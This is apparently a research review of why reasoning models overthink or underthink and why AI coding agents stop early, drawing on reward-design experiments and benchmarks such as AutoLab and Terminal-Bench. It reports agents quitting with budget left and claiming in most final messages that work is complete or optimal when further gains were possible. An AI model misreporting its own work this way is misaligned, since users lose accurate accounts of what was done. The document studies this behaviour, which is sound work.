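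*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, and the tokens it used per request still dropped, so the prospect of a long answer was not the whole cause.

But effort did not fall in every hard case. When two copies of the model took turns on the Hanoi puzzle, they failed even earlier but kept using many tokens, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, Gemini easily solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most, and spent the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

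It is unclear whether the newest models still cut their reasoning short in this way. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still dropped abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size, and longer reasoning did not reliably improve it. But accuracy can collapse without models reasoning less. DeepSeek V3.2 gave up on *TopoBench* puzzles only after long reasoning, and the strongest models in *TuringSpace* reasoned longest about the hardest tasks. These results are evidence against a general tendency to give up early, but they don't follow a single puzzle as it grows past the point of failure, which is where the original drop in reasoning appeared.

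### Does reward cause either one?

The best causal evidence is about reducing overthinking. For the last row of the table above, Chen and colleagues used a relative of DPO to train QwQ to prefer the shorter of two of its own outputs. The preferred output ended after the second correct solution, so it kept one check. On MATH500, the trained model used 45% fewer tokens with almost the same accuracy. On AIME 2024, it used 46% fewer tokens and solved one fewer problem (43.3% instead of 46.7%). When the preferred output ended at the first correct solution, with no check, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 91.0%.

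Aggarwal and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a length reward. L1 is trained with LCPO, which puts a target length in the prompt. AdaptThink trains a model to skip its thinking on questions that don't need it. Each cell gives accuracy and mean token count.

| Model | Simple questions | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.5%, 1,172 | 23.6%, 11,763 |
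| With L1 | 91.1%, 1,037 | 21.8%, 2,853 |
| With AdaptThink | 90.8%, 211 | 25.4%, 10,224 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.1%, 1,588 | 47.7%, 13,858 |
| With L1 | 97.5%, 867 | 34.6%, 4,867 |

L1 removed most of the reasoning on hard problems but, for the 7B model, very little on simple questions, which is the opposite of what a developer would want. The target length in the test prompts, rather than a lasting change in the model, may explain part of this. AdaptThink removed most of the reasoning on simple questions and very little on hard problems.

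Aggarwal and colleagues call overthinking and underthinking "two sides of the same problem." The L1 results for Qwen3-8B support this, since the model thought less on all problems and lost 13 points on hard ones. But they measure underthinking by accuracy on hard problems, which doesn't distinguish a model that abandons good approaches from one that never finds any.

These experiments show that a preference or reward for short answers can reduce overthinking, but not that a reward for correctness created it. A correctness reward could plausibly do so, because GRPO provides no training signal on questions that a model always gets right, and so doesn't remove surplus text from those answers. Habits learned on harder questions can then spread to easier ones, as Wu and colleagues saw when answers to fully solved problems grew longer.

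A reward for correctness could encourage underthinking too. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if a model drops two sound ideas and succeeds with a third, the update also makes dropping the first two more likely. No one seems to have tested this by measuring underthinking in the same model before and after such training.

Comparing finished models does not easily show whether reward causes overthinking or underthinking. The R1-Distill models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning, yet they overthink simple questions and switch thoughts often. The one that Shojaee and colleagues tested also reasoned less on the hardest puzzles. Models can therefore pick up these habits through imitation alone, though R1 itself may have got them from its reward or from its base model.

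In Zhang and colleagues' test, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, produced more short thoughts than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The two models are the same size, but they also learned from different data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the difference. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on and off, which measures the effect of thinking rather than the effect of the reward used in training.

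There is even less evidence on how length penalties affect switching. Song and colleagues' penalty made a model break its reasoning into many more segments, which looks like more switching, but the DLER training left far fewer steps in wrong answers, which looks like less. Neither study checked whether the abandoned lines of reasoning were sound, so the first model may only have been writing in smaller steps, and the second may have dropped good ideas along with bad ones.

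## Do agents stop early because reward taught them to?

Reward can teach an agent to stop early, but there is little evidence that this is why current coding agents do so. An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and decides whether to continue. In training runs with reported turn counts, rewarding results without penalizing the time taken generally made agents work longer. The clearest example of reward teaching a model to stop too soon comes from an image generator.

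### When stopping pays

Suppose a grader keeps the agent's best result so far, which is worth B points. One more step has a chance p of improving it, by m points on average, and costs c points. Stopping now earns B, and taking one more step first earns B + p · m − c on average. The agent should therefore continue as long as

p · m > c.

A 5% chance of gaining 14 points is worth 0.7 points on average, so taking the step raises the expected reward if the penalty for it is less than 0.7 points. If the work shows no gain until the tenth step, the expected gain has to exceed the combined penalty for all ten.

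When the reward depends only on the final result and time is free, c is zero, and stopping can't beat continuing while any improvement is possible. Such a reward also gives the agent no reason to stop when the task is hopeless. (If the grader looks at the last result instead of the best one, more work can do damage, and stopping can pay even when time is free.)

Discounting multiplies the reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. An agent should then continue only if γ · p · m > (1 − γ) · B, where B is the reward for the result it already has and p · m is the expected gain from another step. If γ is 0.99 and the result is worth 0.8 points, the expected gain must be more than about 0.008. If the agent has nothing to hand in, B is zero and it should continue as long as it has any chance of a gain.

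A fixed penalty per step can make an agent quit even when quitting means failing. A classic example is the grid world in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where an agent moves between squares until it reaches an exit worth +1 or an exit worth −1. When the penalty is small, the best policy avoids the bad exit. When it is more than about 1.6 points per step, the best policy is to head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one, because the penalties for staying are worse than the −1. For a simpler case, suppose every move succeeds and the agent is two steps from the bad exit and four from the good one. With a penalty of c per step, the bad exit earns −1 − 2c in total and the good exit earns 1 − 4c, so the bad exit is better once c is above 1.

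Developers can avoid this by penalising length only in successful runs, as some length penalties in maths training did. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, gives a successful run of n tokens a reward of 1 if n is at most a threshold N, and 1 − α · ln(n/N) if n is larger. Failed runs score zero regardless of length.

This reward can still discourage a final check. Suppose α is 0.1, the agent has used its free allowance, and its patch has a 90% chance of being right. A check that makes the run 50% longer lowers the reward for a successful run by 0.04 points. If the check raises the chance of success to 95%, the expected reward rises from 0.90 to 0.91. If the check raises the chance only to 93%, the expected reward falls to 0.89.

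### Agents that leave time unused

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied when agents stop on two benchmarks that score work during a run. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Across 665 runs of seven models, 66% ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. FrontierSWE has 34 software-engineering tasks and a limit of 20 hours. Of the 724 runs with complete grades, 77% ended early, at a median of 53% of the limit. FrontierSWE doesn't record why runs end, but nearly all of the early endings came soon after a graded submission.

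The models differed widely on AutoLab. The last two columns give the points gained after the first 5% of the budget, divided by the allotted budget in one column and by the time the agent worked in the other.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of budget used | Gain per budget allotted | Gain per budget worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
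| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained the least relative to the time they were allowed, but the most relative to the time they worked. This is partly because early work is more productive, so stopping early raises an agent's average rate of gain. But these models also seem to work fast. Between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs of every model were still going, Gemini had the fastest gains and GPT-5.5 the third fastest.

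Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget to find out what triggers a stop. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Their last submission before stopping was a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs. After controlling for the timing of submissions, the researchers found that neither recent improvement nor the current score predicted stopping.

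On AutoLab, agents claimed in 86.7% of their final messages that the work was complete, and mentioned time in only 3.4%. Agents checked the clock in only about a tenth of runs. In about a quarter of the messages, they claimed that the result had reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. These claims were somewhat informative, since another run of the same model later did better in 24% of such cases, compared with 46% for other claims of completion.

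Many of the stopped runs could probably have scored higher. The researchers compared each one with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and were still working. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Those agents may have had better ideas left, so an agent forced to go on might have gained less. This is less of a concern because the gains were similar or larger when the AutoLab runs were also matched on recent progress. On a third benchmark, EdgeBench, the software doesn't let agents stop. Of the progress models made there between hours 2 and 12, 31% to 43% came after hour 6.

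Whether stopping is a mistake still depends on how much improvement would justify the extra time. The agents seem to have ignored m, the stopping rule's term for the size of the likely improvement. Zheng and colleagues found that m depends on headroom, the distance between a run's best score and the level that other runs reach on the task. When a run was 10 points behind others of the same model, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. A long spell without progress did not make the next improvement smaller. It did make it less likely, though this effect was clear only on FrontierSWE.

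When two runs of GLM-5.2 on the same task had used 35% of their budget, both had gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run with 65 points then gained another 22.7, while the run with 91 gained only 1.0. An agent that gave up after a fixed period without progress would have treated both runs the same way.

Zheng and colleagues model when an agent should stop, assuming that its chance of improving depends on time and recent progress, and that the size of an improvement depends on headroom, the room left to improve. They prove that an agent with enough headroom should continue even after a long stretch without improvement, and that one with too little should stop even if it has just improved. The length of the stretch can change the decision only when headroom is between those two levels. Using one setting for how much time counts against continuing, they estimate that the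 length of the stretch would have changed the decision at 20% of steps on AutoLab and 28% on FrontierSWE.

### When time runs out first

Early stopping was much less common on a benchmark with a short time limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, with partial credit and a 90-minute limit. Of the 660 unresolved runs whose endings it reports, 518 (79%) ran out of time while the agent was still working, 124 (19%) ended because the agent stopped by itself, and the rest were technical failures.

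In 14 runs, the agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75 out of 1. On one task, seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Other agents stopped with most of the work undone. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11 on its early exits, compared with 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code. The high-scoring agents seem to have checked their work poorly, while the low-scoring ones seem to have given up, although an agent that scores 0.11 may also believe that it has finished.

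The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference from AutoLab. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 and 85 minutes per task on the 90-minute benchmark. Most AutoLab budgets were two hours, and 21% of that is about 25 minutes. So neither model stops after a fixed amount of time.

A habit of stopping after handing in work could explain both results. An AutoLab agent can commit a working version early and then improve it for hours, so it soon has something to hand in. The command-line tasks require a finished product that agents often can't complete in 90 minutes, so many agents never reach the point where they would stop. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and software, so this explanation needs a direct test.

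### A reward that taught a model to stop

Both benchmarks test finished models, so neither can show what training caused. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward for stopping and kept the starting model, prompts and random seed the same. The model draws an image from a description, inspects it, and then either edits it or declares it done, with a limit of three edits.

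In the main version, the model lost 0.5 points for declaring a wrong image done and earned nothing beyond the image's score for declaring a right one done. If the model assigns probability q to an image being right, the expected penalty for stopping is 0.5 · (1 − q) points. Leaving aside what an edit might do to the image, stopping is as good as continuing only when the model is certain the image is right.

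The other version added a bonus for declaring a right image done and a 0.5-point penalty for editing one that was already right. With this penalty, an unnecessary edit loses as many points as a wrong stop, so even without the bonus, stopping and editing have the same expected reward at q = 0.5. After 500 updates, the model trained this way failed 116 times, and in 112 of those failures it declared a wrong image done. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% for the main version.

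This is good evidence that the reward for stopping can cause early stopping, because almost nothing else changed between the two runs. But this was only one pair of runs, and the bonus and the penalty were applied together, so we can't tell which mattered more. An image model that makes at most three edits is also very different from a coding agent that works for hours.

Making the model reluctant to stop can also lead it to spoil a correct result. In one example, the main version's first image correctly showed four giraffes. The model counted only three, asked for another giraffe, and kept editing until it ran out of rounds, ending with five.

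### Turn counts in agent training

Coding agents trained without a time penalty have tended to take more turns. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 122-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks. The reward was the number of checks passed divided by 20, with no discount, and turns were not penalized. The average attempt during training grew from 10.4 turns to about 21, then leveled off. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of 89 tasks, the share solved rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

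The model also kept working when it was making no progress, as we would expect when taking longer carries no penalty. On six tasks it failed to solve, it used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40. The two models had different limits and settings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) found similar growth in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose runs went from about 20 turns to over 30 as it passed more checks. The reward included some unspecified shaping, so this is weaker evidence about what happens when the reward doesn't penalize taking longer.

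A length penalty doesn't necessarily make agents stop sooner. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward because turn counts were growing out of control. Runs still grew past 50 turns with no sign of leveling off, the opposite of what the stopping rule predicts. They mention two failed variants but don't give a formula for either or report how often agents stopped with work unfinished. The penalty may have been too weak, or training may have broken down, as it seems to have done in some maths runs whose outputs grew under a length penalty.

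*Progress-SQL* (2026) provides a cleaner test of discounting. It trained a model to write database queries and correct them after feedback, with a correct query earning less reward the more turns it took. Without this discount, the number of turns first fell and then rebounded to a high level, and accuracy dropped on the final test, which allowed only one attempt. The researchers explain that late corrections then earned as much reward as early ones, so the model had less reason to get the first query right. The discount seems to have taught the model to succeed sooner, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also taught the model to give up.

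Rewarding agents for the final result may teach them to persist, because persisting can get them the reward. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training didn't consistently improve individual actions. Trained agents had little advantage early in a run and sometimes did worse than the original model, but they recovered better from errors later. Their advantage shrank, and could reverse, when they had few turns.

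### Which explanation fits?

If a penalty on turns or tokens had taught agents to stop well, they would stop when little remained to gain, so a run that was far behind would continue longer than one near the top. The AutoLab and FrontierSWE agents didn't do this. They could still have learned a cruder habit from such a penalty, such as stopping as soon as they had something to submit, and the speed of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 would be consistent with training that favored efficiency. We can't tell whether they did without knowing how their developers rewarded them. The agents' rare mentions of time don't settle the question either, because a model can learn to save turns without writing about it, just as the model that left out unchanged class methods never mentioned doing so.

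Training can also penalize time unintentionally. Yang and colleagues started 560 runs for every batch of 512 and canceled the slowest, so those runs never earned any reward. This favors tasks and approaches that finish quickly. Turn counts still doubled, but the cancellations may have limited the growth.

Training on tasks that end with a submission fits the behavior better. If this training were the cause, agents would stop after handing in work, whether or not the latest version was an improvement, and would say the work is complete. When a training task has a fixed set of tests, an agent can't earn more reward once its code passes them all, so it loses little by always stopping after it submits a solution it believes in. On an open-ended task like those in AutoLab, the same habit means missing any improvements the agent could have made in the remaining hours. But the only evidence for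 this explanation is that it matches the pattern. No one seems to have trained otherwise identical agents on tasks with and without a natural finish and compared when they stop.

Agents could also learn to stop early from imitation, because example runs end with a submission and a closing message. If so, the habit should appear before any reinforcement learning, and the *T1* experiments offer some evidence that it does. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the original model averaged 41 turns, the version fine-tuned on successful example runs averaged 32, and the version with reinforcement learning on top averaged 94. Imitation seems to have shortened the runs and reward to have lengthened them. However, the fine-tuned model had a limit of 100 turns in at least some of these tests and the final model had 500, which probably exaggerates the difference.

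One of those tasks was to write a single file that would run as both Python and C. The fine-tuned model wrote a working file, tested it, and declared itself finished after 23 turns, but it failed because it had left a compiled program in the folder. The model trained with reinforcement learning took 44 turns and deleted the compiled program before finishing. In this case, reward seems to have corrected a premature finish.

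Context limits are a less likely cause. If agents stopped because they were running out of context, stopping should track context length more closely than it tracks submitting work. When Zheng and colleagues controlled for context length and recent tool use on AutoLab, agents were still more likely to stop soon after an improvement, and the timing of submissions again accounted for that link. Losing context can even make runs longer. In one of Yang and colleagues' training runs, 98.3% of attempts to summarize the full history failed, so agents forgot what they had done and repeated it. The agents' average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more of their runs hit the time limit.

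About 11% of the stops on AutoLab were probably accidental. The agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a command as ordinary text instead of running it, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. In 66% of these cases, another run of the same model went on to do better. A program that detected these mistakes and prompted the agent to continue could recover some of the lost performance without changing the reward.
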